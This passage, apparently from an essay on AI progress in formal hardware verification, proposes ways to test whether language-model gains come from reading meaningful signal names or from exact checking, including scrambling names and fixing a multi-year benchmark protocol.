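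The data explanation leads to a similar forecast for a different reason. A language model can read a design's source code, where a signal might be named something like "timer_off", and draw on what people have written about similar circuits. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could scramble the names, as in the test suggested for Lean, and remove the comments. If most of the gains survive, exact checking with weak partial feedback is the better explanation.

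A fair test would require fixing the details in advance. Researchers could freeze today's best tools, choose designs that no developer has seen, and run every new tool on the same machines each year until the end of 2028. They would need to record running times as well as counts, report invariants separately from checks of a fixed number of steps, and include several older versions of the tools to show the earlier trend.
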